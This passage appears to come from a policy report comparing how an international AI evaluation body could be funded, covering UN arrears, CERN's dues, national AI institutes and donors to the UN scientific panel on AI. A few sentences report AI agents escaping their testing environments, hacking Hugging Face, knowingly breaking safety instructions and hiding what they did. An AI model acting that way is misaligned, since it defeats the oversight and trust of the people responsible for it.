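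One of the UN's own rules made the problem worse. If the UN spent less than its budget, it had to return the difference to members as a credit against their next bills, even if it had spent less because they had not paid. Suppose the UN had a budget of $100 and members paid only $80. It could spend only $80, but the rule treated the other $20 as money left over. The next year it would have to credit members $20 and could bill them for only $80. If they again paid four-fifths of their bills, it would receive $64.

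The General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June 2026 for a four-year trial period. The UN now has to return unspent money only if it has the cash, as *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (UN News, 2026) explains. The change doesn't make member states pay what they owe, and two days later officials were still warning that the UN could run out of money by the end of August (Louis, 2026, *UN risks going broke by August end*).

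Spending cuts had not solved the problem either. The UN had cut its regular budget for 2026 by about 7 percent, to $3.45 billion, and abolished some 2,900 jobs (*The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, 2026). A smaller budget lowers each member's bill, but a government that wants concessions can refuse to pay a small bill as easily as a large one. The Trump administration had demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for its support. In August it told Congress that it planned to pay $850 million of the roughly $5 billion the United States owed (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). The payment would be the administration's largest since it made those demands, but would leave more than $4 billion unpaid.

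An AI body inside the UN system could have the same problem even if its members liked its work. If its money came from the UN's regular budget, it would be short of cash whenever the UN was. A separate treaty that gave the body its own dues and bank account would protect it from shortfalls at other agencies, but not from a government that had stopped paying dues to every agency.

### How CERN gets its money

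CERN bases each member's share on the country's average net national income over three recent years, so a recession reduces a member's bill gradually. Members' contributions total more than CHF 1.2 billion a year. Germany pays about a fifth of that, and Germany and the United Kingdom together pay a little over a third. CERN would be in serious trouble if both stopped paying, but it depends on them less than the IAEA depends on the United States and China.

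Each June, CERN's council considers a budget for the coming year and a plan for the next five years, which it moves forward by a year each time. Members can still change the forecasts for the later years, but managers can see cuts coming and can order equipment that takes years to build. An AI evaluator with the same notice could sign long contracts for computing power.

CERN's penalty for not paying is much like the IAEA's. A member loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current year and the year before. CERN's council can also expel a member that fails to meet its obligations. Since members of both institutions risk losing their vote, that risk can hardly explain why one institution gets its money and the other doesn't.

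CERN's income has not always been steady. In 1996 Germany, which was still paying for reunification, pressed for lower contributions, and the members agreed to cut them by 7 to 10 percent. CERN borrowed money to finish the Large Hadron Collider, its main particle accelerator. But because the governments had negotiated the cut and told CERN about it in advance, CERN could plan around the smaller sum more easily than the IAEA can plan around a larger one that may not arrive.

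### Members that left and a collider without a budget

Some countries have left CERN to save money. Yugoslavia, one of the founders, withdrew in 1961. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave and spend its contribution, about €20 million a year, on other research. Physicists protested, and the chancellor reversed the decision within two weeks. An international AI evaluator would be unlikely to have similar support, since few voters or scientists would suffer directly if their country stopped paying for AI tests.

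CERN has also excluded a partner for political reasons. Russia was never a member, but it had observer status, and its institutes helped build and run experiments. CERN's council suspended that status after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and most of the cooperation ended in November 2024. CERN then had to find other ways to provide equipment that Russia had promised. If members of an AI body wanted to exclude a country, they would also have to consider the cost of replacing its contributions, and the body might lose access to that country's models.

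The present dispute is about the Future Circular Collider, a proposed machine in a tunnel about 91 kilometres long. CERN puts the cost of the first stage at about CHF 15 billion, roughly twelve years of its members' contributions. It hopes to cover much of this from its normal budget over a long period but would also need extra money. A German official said in 2024 that the plan was unaffordable and that Germany would not pay more for it. Some physicists would prefer a cheaper machine. Members were due to decide around 2028.

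In December 2025 private donors, including the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, pledged about €860 million towards the new collider, only about 5 percent of its cost. The money was earmarked for that machine while member governments were still deciding whether to build it. Dues have reliably funded CERN's existing laboratory, but CERN must still persuade governments, and now donors, to pay for something new.

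### Why payment has been steadier at CERN

CERN's members receive benefits in return for their contributions. Their companies can win contracts for magnets, electronics and construction, which CERN tries to spread among member countries. If a firm from a country that has received few contracts bids within 20 percent of the lowest price, CERN may let it win by matching that price. Scientists from member countries get jobs and a leading part in famous experiments. Ministers can cite these benefits when asked to justify the contributions.

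CERN also does not judge countries or companies. It has never found a country in breach of a treaty, and its physics results have not driven away any company's customers. A government that stopped paying would lose access to the laboratory without avoiding any criticism.

Both explanations are plausible, but there may be a simpler one, which is that the two institutions have different members. Of CERN's 25 members in 2025, 20 belonged to the European Union, and all the EU states had paid their IAEA dues in full that year. They paid the agency that inspects their nuclear industries as reliably as they paid CERN. The United States and China, which account for the largest share of the IAEA's late payments, are not members of CERN, so it has never had to collect dues from them.

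If so, a group of willing countries could probably fund an AI evaluator reliably through dues. Finland, Norway, Germany and most of the other European countries behind the Stubb–Støre appeal already pay CERN. But most of the models the body tested would come from the United States and China, which would not be members. If those two countries did join, the founders would have to decide whether to charge them according to their wealth. Capping every share at 10 percent would make the body less vulnerable to losing any one member's money, but Kenya and Brazil might fairly object to paying more so that the richest members could pay less.

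Copying CERN's benefits would be harder. The obvious large contracts for an evaluator to offer would be for computing power, but many of the possible suppliers also build AI models or invest in companies that do. The body would have to avoid buying from the firms it tested, or at least keep its purchasing staff well separated from its testers. It could more safely offer members training, posts for their specialists and test software to use at home. It could suspend some of these benefits for a country in arrears. The IAEA has a milder practice: since 1997, when deciding on technical aid projects, it has considered how much of a separate voluntary target each country has paid. An evaluator should not withhold urgent safety warnings, because that would endanger people who were not responsible for the missed payments.

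### What proposals for a "CERN for AI" copy

People have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for several quite different plans. The closest copy of CERN's funding is one of the options that Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered for their consortium of evaluators. It would have adopted CERN's scale of contributions without building a laboratory or an expensive machine.

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues outlined follows the shared laboratory model instead. In 2023, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open data for training AI, petitioned governments to build a public computing facility with about 100,000 advanced chips. LAION also cited CERN as its model and called for public funding, but it gave no formula for dividing the cost.

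The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a much more detailed blueprint in January 2025. It estimated that a European-led laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years and expected both governments and private partners to contribute. That is at least €10 billion a year, or about eight times what CERN's members pay. Governments that hesitate over a CHF 15 billion collider, with the cost spread across more than a decade, would probably find it very hard to agree on dues that large.

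European Commission plans have mainly used CERN's name, not its funding model. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres and described the partnership behind it as akin to a CERN for AI. The money would come from the EU, national governments and private investors who expect a return. No country would owe a yearly share under a new treaty, and companies could use the computers to develop commercial products. Later that year the Commission began a smaller research scheme, RAISE, with €107 million from the EU's research programme. RAISE gets some of CERN's stability indirectly, because the EU's budget comes largely from national contributions based on income and governments fix its limits for seven years at a time. But no country pays dues to RAISE itself, so it has to compete with every other use of the research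 budget.

Most of these plans are for developing or studying AI, and a laboratory that trained advanced models would need someone else to evaluate them. An evaluation body with the $100 million annual budget used in the earlier examples would cost less than a tenth as much as CERN. If CERN's members split the $100 million by the formula they use for CERN, Germany would owe about $20 million a year.

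## Annual government budgets: the national AI institutes and their network

A government can pay for AI testing at home without negotiating a treaty or waiting for other countries' dues. The UK's AI Security Institute expects £60 million (about $80 million) a year, not far below the $100 million budget of the hypothetical evaluation body in the earlier examples. But the ministers who provide such money can usually also decide what an institute tests and who runs it.

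### How much money, and for how long

The UK's science and technology ministry, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million, 9 percent less, for each of the next four years. At 3 percent inflation, £60 million in the last of those four years would buy what about £55 million buys in the first. The ministry intends the money to maintain current operations, although the models the institute has to test will keep changing. The same plan raises the budget of the National Measurement System, which looks after the country's measurement standards, from £131 million to £145 million.

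Four years is a long period for a government budget to cover. CaSE, a British group that campaigns for science, notes in its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) that this was the first multi-year budget since 2022, and welcomes the greater security. However, DSIT calls its figures a guide and may move money away from programmes that underspend or underperform.

Ministers can also add money. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spreading that sum over the four years of the plan would raise the institute's budget by half, to £90 million a year. The promise came after OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused security incidents during testing. If public alarm prompted the increase, funding may fall when the alarm fades. The announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor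 unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), also promised to help British AI firms grow, so the ministers who pay for the tests also want to expand an industry that those tests might hold back.

The American institute has much less money and can plan only a year ahead. It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

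For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million of it through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. Congressional leaders announced the funding agreement in January, three months after the financial year began.

The administration has asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. The centre could gain $17 million while the laboratories around it lost staff whose expertise it might need. In November the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

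Canada's 2024 federal budget gave its institute an initial C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute; the government had founded the centre in 2022 with S$50 million. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, draws on the EU's seven-year budget.

| Institute | Funding | Term | Legal basis | Who can change its mandate |
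|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | To March 2030, as a guide | Ministerial decision | Ministers |
| US centre (CAISSI) | About $10 million a year; $28 million requested for 2027 | One year | A unit of an existing agency, with no law of its own | The commerce secretary and the White House |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024/25 | Government decision | Ministers |
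| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million for the host centre | A founding sum, not a yearly budget | Government appointment of a university centre | The government |
| EU AI Office | A share of the EU budget | Yearly budgets within seven-year limits | Commission decision, with powers under the EU's AI Act | The Commission; for its legal powers, the European Parliament and national governments |

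### What ministers changed

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work towards national security. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how bias and discrimination were dropped from its remit. This was the second change to the institute's mandate in 15 months. It had £66 million for the financial year starting that April, so it is unlikely to have dropped those subjects for lack of money.

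The AI Security Institute kept publishing after the change. Its researchers have since compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models, and published a study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. These reports may be entirely accurate, but they don't cover whether a model treats job applicants of different races fairly, because a minister, rather than the institute's testers, chose to leave that subject out.

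The institute also remains close to the government, as a directorate of DSIT rather than a separate agency. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung both the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These ties could help ministers understand test results quickly, but a foreign government that disliked a result might reasonably ask whether the institute was acting as a laboratory or as part of the British state. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

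The American centre has changed far more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the consortium would build a system for evaluating AI and promote the use of American AI. Those two jobs can conflict, because an honest evaluation may give people a reason not to use a product.

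The centre then lost two directors in four months. The first lost the job in April 2026, within days of being hired. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Other staff have left too. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

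Control also moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in about April Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. One of these co-managers is Michael Kratsios, who had presented the US position at the Security Council. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

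The centre's partners have continued to publish some work. In October the company Scale released DualChem, a test of the risks AI models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from the partnership. But publishing a test is different from publishing how a named company's model performed on it.

### Money or ministers

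Funding problems explain little of this. The centre was still receiving its usual allocation when it stopped publishing. Neither a budget cut nor late payment can explain why a director was fired within days, or why White House officials were allowed to share the management.

The small budget may have made the damage worse. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people. Moving three senior officials out of a team that size would remove much of its leadership, while a centre with 300 staff might have had deputies ready to take over. A larger institute could also keep publishing more easily when its director changed.

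Moving the centre closer to the president may bring it more prominence and money, as some people argue, according to ABC News, but the money would not make it more independent. According to the $28 million request, the centre would advance American "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", analyse advanced Chinese models, and test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Even if an evaluator with those aims tested a Chinese model perfectly, it might convince hardly anyone in Beijing. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre. The company may simply want a competent tester, but if the centre passed an OpenAI model, outsiders would have some reason to question whether the evaluation was impartial.

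Even if Congress had guaranteed the centre $28 million a year until 2036, the administration could still have replaced its director and changed its priorities. The British institute has a four-year plan and the American one has a yearly budget, yet politicians narrowed the work of both.

A law can make such changes harder. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put the American centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law. The EU AI Office has stronger legal protection. The Commission could move its staff or replace its head, but would need the consent of the European Parliament and national governments to take away the office's powers under the AI Act. Even so, EU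 politicians have already used new legislation to delay some of the Act's obligations, so a law mainly forces them to make such changes publicly.

### What the network is

The national institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The United States hosted the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, when the group was still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

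The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* set four priorities for its members, including research and common methods for testing, which they would pursue "in line with our mandates". A government that changes its institute's mandate therefore also changes what the institute can do for the network. Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised members to choose work where they could achieve more together than separately, such as agreeing on safety standards.

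The network's members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Neither that announcement nor the institute's account of the network's July 2026 meeting mentions a common budget or a secretariat. At the network's launch, NIST announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images, but that money was for one subject and did not give the network its own staff.

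This arrangement is cheap, and no government can bankrupt the network by leaving it. But the network has no reserve to pay for a joint test if the usual institutes are too busy or their ministers assign them other work.

### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests, all of them in its first year.

| Published | What the institutes tested | Leaders | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
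| November 2024 | One model on mathematics, reading and general knowledge | US, UK, Singapore | Joint leader |
| February 2025 | Safety in ten languages; hacking ability | Singapore, Japan, UK | Comments on the hacking results |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking | Singapore, UK | None |

The tests were mainly meant to find out why evaluators get different results. In the first, the three teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and recorded choices such as how random and how long its replies could be. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, they also ran the model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect.

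In the second, the institutes gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts, and an AI system scored the answers. People then checked the scores and disagreed with them on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of those in Telugu, an Indian language. An evaluator relying only on automatic scoring could have got about one in five Japanese results wrong.

The third exercise used AI systems as judges of agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. The judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on which model was judging. Its report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), explains that the test results were not the main focus, because the methods were still new. Improving methods is a sensible use of a joint exercise, but none of the three exercises tested whether a company should release a model.

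The work was also unevenly shared. Singapore and the UK helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each. In the third, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is a wealthy country, so national wealth can't fully explain the difference. The study recommends that every participant get direct access to the models, lead part of the work and have the right to publish. Without these, a country can contribute to a test but be unable to check the result.

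### Whether the United States withdrew

In less than a year, the United States went from leading the joint tests to not being listed as a participant. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list it among the participants in the second exercise, though *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* credits it with some comments on the analysis. The report on the third exercise does not list it either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* states that the United States withdrew from joint testing, which is a stronger claim than the official documents support.

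But the American centre did not leave the network. It hosted the San Diego meeting and was still listed as a member in July 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the centre will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. None of these documents records a formal decision to withdraw from testing.

The timing suggests that politics played a part, because the second exercise appeared three weeks after Trump returned to office. A centre with $10 million might also have decided it could not spare the staff. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no joint exercise published after July 2025, so the other nine members have not published one either.

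### The first guidance

The network's main product since then is a guide to automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. The members completed it around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In the guide, the members tell outside evaluators to define what they want to measure before they begin, check automatic scores against human ones and record every change to a test.

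NAAIMES's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), would reduce some of the disagreements that a shared body is meant to settle. Under the guide, evaluators should mark every model by the same criteria, but may use different prompts for different models to find the best each can do. The guide lets evaluators decide how to balance the number of attempts against the cost, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. A rich institute and a poor one could therefore both follow the guide and still publish different results for the same model.

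It also leaves out some of the most important tests: attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It does not cover agents either, although much of its advice applies to them. It was published in the same month that OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environments. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

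Some members have published their own advice. France's institute suggests that evaluators with little time or money start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. Canada's institute argues for sharing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that would help an attacker.

### Whether the network makes a new body unnecessary

The network did not need a treaty, and it kept working when the United States stopped taking part in the tests, a loss that might have crippled a single organisation. The other members still completed the exercise on agents. If Congress abolished the American centre, the British institute would lose no funding. If ministers closed the British institute, evaluators elsewhere could keep using Inspect, because anyone can download it.

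That resilience depends heavily on the UK. Its £60 million makes up more than four-fifths of the combined yearly funding of the British, American and Canadian institutes. The UK also coordinates the network and has helped lead every joint test. Other members have money too, but a British decision to spend less on international work could harm the network more than the American one did.

A more basic objection is that each institute answers to one government. Ten institutes could address this by agreeing in advance to test the same models and publish their results separately, since a single government could then suppress only its own institute's results. The network has no such agreement. Even if it had one, Chinese officials could still dismiss a unanimous result because China is not a member.

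The network is well suited to developing methods, and a new body that ignored it would waste money repeating the work. It is much less suited to judging companies from its members' own countries. Suppose the British institute found that an American model could help someone attack a power grid, while the American centre had tested the same model and published nothing. British ministers would have to decide whether to publish a finding that might damage relations with Washington, and the other eight members would have no right to see the evidence.

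## Donor funding: the UN scientific panel on AI

No single government runs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so it avoids the main weakness of the national institutes. But the panel depends on donations. In its first report, published in July 2026, it thanks three governments and a foundation and acknowledges that it could not have done its work without them. The report omits the amounts and terms of their donations, which critics soon began to ask about.

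### What member states agreed

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025. According to the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 experts review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. They write one summary report a year, which must not prescribe policy, and shorter briefs when they see a need, but they do not test models.

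More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the Secretary-General's 40 nominees, whose terms end in February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The United States voted no and called the panel a "significant overreach" (Euronews, 2026).

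Member states wanted the Secretary-General to provide the panel's staff support "within existing resources", which in practice meant without new money from the UN's regular budget. Those resources were already stretched because many members had not paid their dues. The resolution invites governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to make voluntary contributions, for example to pay for travel by people from developing countries. It calls for these contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency". But it sets no limit on one donor's share and no rules about the conditions donors can attach, and nothing in it would stop OpenAI or Alibaba from contributing.

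Candidates for the panel had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it does not say when a member should stay out of a discussion.

Governments can also put pressure on the panel without changing its funding. They may decide whether it continues in its present form when they review the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027, according to a panel press release (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). If the report annoyed enough governments, they could rewrite the panel's mandate more than a year before its members' terms end.

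### The office that hosts the panel

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates the panel's secretariat. It also promotes the Global Digital Compact, so it has its own policy aims. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that member states did not want ODET to be the secretariat. They preferred to draw on a working group of the UN bodies that deal with AI.

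The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 21 people in the panel's secretariat, nine from ODET and the rest from other parts of the UN. Two of the ODET staff handle fundraising and logistics.

ODET also has its own donors, whose aims may differ from those of the panel's donors. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* lists a $1 million grant to ODET to design AI centres that would help poorer countries catch up. The foundation is not on the panel's list of donors, but if the panel found that such centres were a poor use of money, the finding could hurt ODET, which hosts the panel.

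The panel has some protection. Three people from the UN University who helped edit and draft the report answered to the panel on its content. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The panel therefore has more freedom than the climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Still, ODET's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, promoted the preliminary report as "independently verified" while also coordinating the secretariat, and a sceptical reader might want that assurance from someone without such a role.

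### What the donors gave

The preliminary report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam, says it wants to steer the digital revolution toward "shared power, prosperity, and possibility". The report acknowledges the donors' "financial and in-kind contributions" without separating the two. An in-kind contribution might be a meeting room, flights or a member of staff on loan.

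The published list names the donors but not the amounts they gave, so outsiders can't tell how much the panel depends on each one. Suppose the four donors gave $2 million in one year. If each gave $500,000, the panel would lose a quarter of its money if one left. If one gave $1.85 million and the others $50,000 each, the largest donor could nearly close the panel by leaving.

The sums involved may be quite small. In the three months or so before its July report, the panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. At the climate panel's rates for travel and meetings, bringing all 40 members together would cost about CHF 187,000. Many foundations could afford that, so a fairly modest donor could become indispensable.

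Spain has published more about its gift than the panel has. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation reported in *The Government establishes in the Valencian Community a United Nations division* (2025) that the government had approved €3 million in May 2025 for a new ODET division in Valencia. The division would study AI standards and risk classification and support the secretariats of the UN's new digital initiatives for two years. The ministry hoped it would help the region recover from floods and move Spain's model of AI "to the center of international negotiations". The ministry did not say how much of the money would go to the panel, which did not exist yet.

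The money was earmarked and had an openly political aim. The timing was also awkward, because Spain was funding ODET, the office that would later host the panel, while the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica were leading the negotiations to create it. That does not show that the money decided the choice of host, since ODET was already an obvious candidate after serving as secretariat for the UN's earlier advisory body on AI.

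In February 2026 the ministry mentioned the €3 million again in *The Spaniard Román Orús, appointed by the United Nations as a member* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026), which announced that a Spanish physicist had joined the panel. However, donations do not seem to have determined how many seats each country got. The United States and China are not on the list of donors, yet each has two members, the maximum for any nationality. Germany also has two, while Spain and Japan have one each.

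### Five proposals for showing independence

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published a week after the preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". They stressed that the missing details were not evidence of capture. But they found it awkward that a panel that warns about AI power being concentrated in a few rich countries and companies is funded by three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

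Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism came from a supporter of the idea. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has itself received grants from the Omidyar Network and disclosed this in a note at the end.

The group made five proposals:

1. Publish the method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching conclusions when members disagree.
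2. Publish meeting summaries, the evidence that outsiders submit and the panel's responses to expert comments.
3. Show where members disagree and how confident they are in each finding.
4. Publish every member's interests and every donor's amounts and conditions, and set up a committee with rules for when members must stand aside.
5. Pay for the panel with ring-fenced or pooled contributions, and separate its scientific work from the secretariat.

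The panel could carry out the first three by itself, but the last two would need help from member states and the UN Secretariat.

The disclosures would cost little, and other bodies already make them. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' disclosure forms. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The climate panel keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Full publication might deter some experts who do private consulting, but the UN had 2,600 applicants for 40 places and could probably find others.

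Ring-fencing would stop ODET from spending the panel's money on anything else. Pooling the money, so that nobody could match one government's gift to a particular piece of work, would be harder. Spain's €3 million paid for an office in Valencia that a minister can visit and voters can see. A common fund could not offer that, so Spain might have given it less. The pool would also need an administrator outside ODET, because otherwise the panel would still rely on its host to raise and release the money.

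The third proposal concerns how the panel reports agreement. The preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Forty experts from different fields and countries are bound to disagree about AI, and readers who cannot see where they disagreed may suspect that someone played down their differences to please a sponsor.

Tucker and colleagues also criticise the preliminary report's evidence. The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. More money for the panel would not solve this while its mandate is to review existing research. Somebody else would have to pay for independent tests, and the report describes the institutions that could do them as "embryonic". A public testing body would publish its own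 results, which would give the panel better evidence to review.

### Members who work for technology companies

Four of the 40 members of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI work mainly for large American technology companies. The panel's *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian, is a managing director at Sberbank, a bank that also develops AI models. Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs a research laboratory.

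Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The panel's July press release calls its members "independent of any government, company or institution", which is not literally true, because someone who works for Meta is not independent of Meta. The members do serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise has some value, but an employee still has reasons to avoid embarrassing an employer.

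There is a good case for including company staff. They may know about a weakness in a popular test, or a change in how developers train models, months before anybody publishes it. They can also bring experience that has little to do with building the largest models. Tadesse, for example, leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. Excluding them would not keep the industry out, because companies fund much of the AI research in universities. The panel's other members also outnumber the four by nine to one.

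The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested excluding people with direct ties to industry or government from the main committee, but allowing up to three specialists with industry ties in each working group. The panel could get a similar result without removing anyone if company staff provided information about their employers and competitors but took no part in drafting or approving the passages about those companies. The rule would have to cover competitors because a Google employee also has an interest in what the panel writes about OpenAI.

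Governments set up the AI panel without such a rule. Oweke points out that they gave the climate and biodiversity panels a plenary of member states to decide procedures, including those on conflicts of interest. For the AI panel, governments left those decisions to the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, who had to make them while producing a first report in about three months.

### The Byline Times investigation

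On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Some links between panel members and investors in AI companies are easy to confirm. Microsoft and Google each employ a panel member, and they have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. But employing a member is different from funding the panel's work. The panel's donor list includes no AI company and shows no money from OpenAI's or Anthropic's backers.

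The UN's acknowledgement may also sound worse than it is. A person with a conflict of interest might be biased but can still judge fairly. Member states required disclosure because they expected some experts to have such conflicts. In its FAQ, the panel defends its impartiality by citing this requirement and the fact that its members serve in a personal capacity. This defence would be much more convincing if the public could read the disclosures.

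### Whether any finding changed

There is no public evidence that a donor, an employer or a UN official changed any of the panel's findings. The panel published its first brief four days before the Byline Times story. The brief was about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face in July, and the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its conclusions. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

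That is a harsh verdict on a company in which Microsoft has a large stake, and the presence of a Microsoft employee did not prevent it. It is weaker evidence about the donors' influence, because Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network had little to lose from criticism of OpenAI. A better test would be a finding that hurt one of them, such as a conclusion that the approach to AI Spain hopes to promote through its gift does not work.

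Donors could also influence which subjects the panel chooses. Tucker and colleagues ask why the preliminary report puts so much emphasis on the most advanced models and catastrophic risks, and less on the harm that existing systems do. They think this emphasis resembles the research interests of some prominent members, and they do not attribute it to donors. But the panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects, so outsiders cannot rule out influence from either members' interests or donors.

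Doubts about the panel's funding arose because the panel did not disclose the terms. It could have avoided many of these doubts by publishing a single page listing the amount, purpose and end date of each donor's support, and any conditions. The September press release repeated the limits on the secretariat's role but did not mention donors.

Disclosure could have strengthened the critics' argument if, for example, the page had shown that Spain paid 80 percent of the costs. But the panel could then have looked for more donors, and readers would have been arguing about a known figure.

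A small, new body is especially vulnerable to this kind of doubt. The panel had existed for about a year and had published only one preliminary report and one brief when its independence became a public issue.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned in 2023, has a simpler arrangement. The UK's AI Security Institute has provided its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the report, also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The report's experts review published evidence, as the panel does, but concentrate on the risks of advanced AI.

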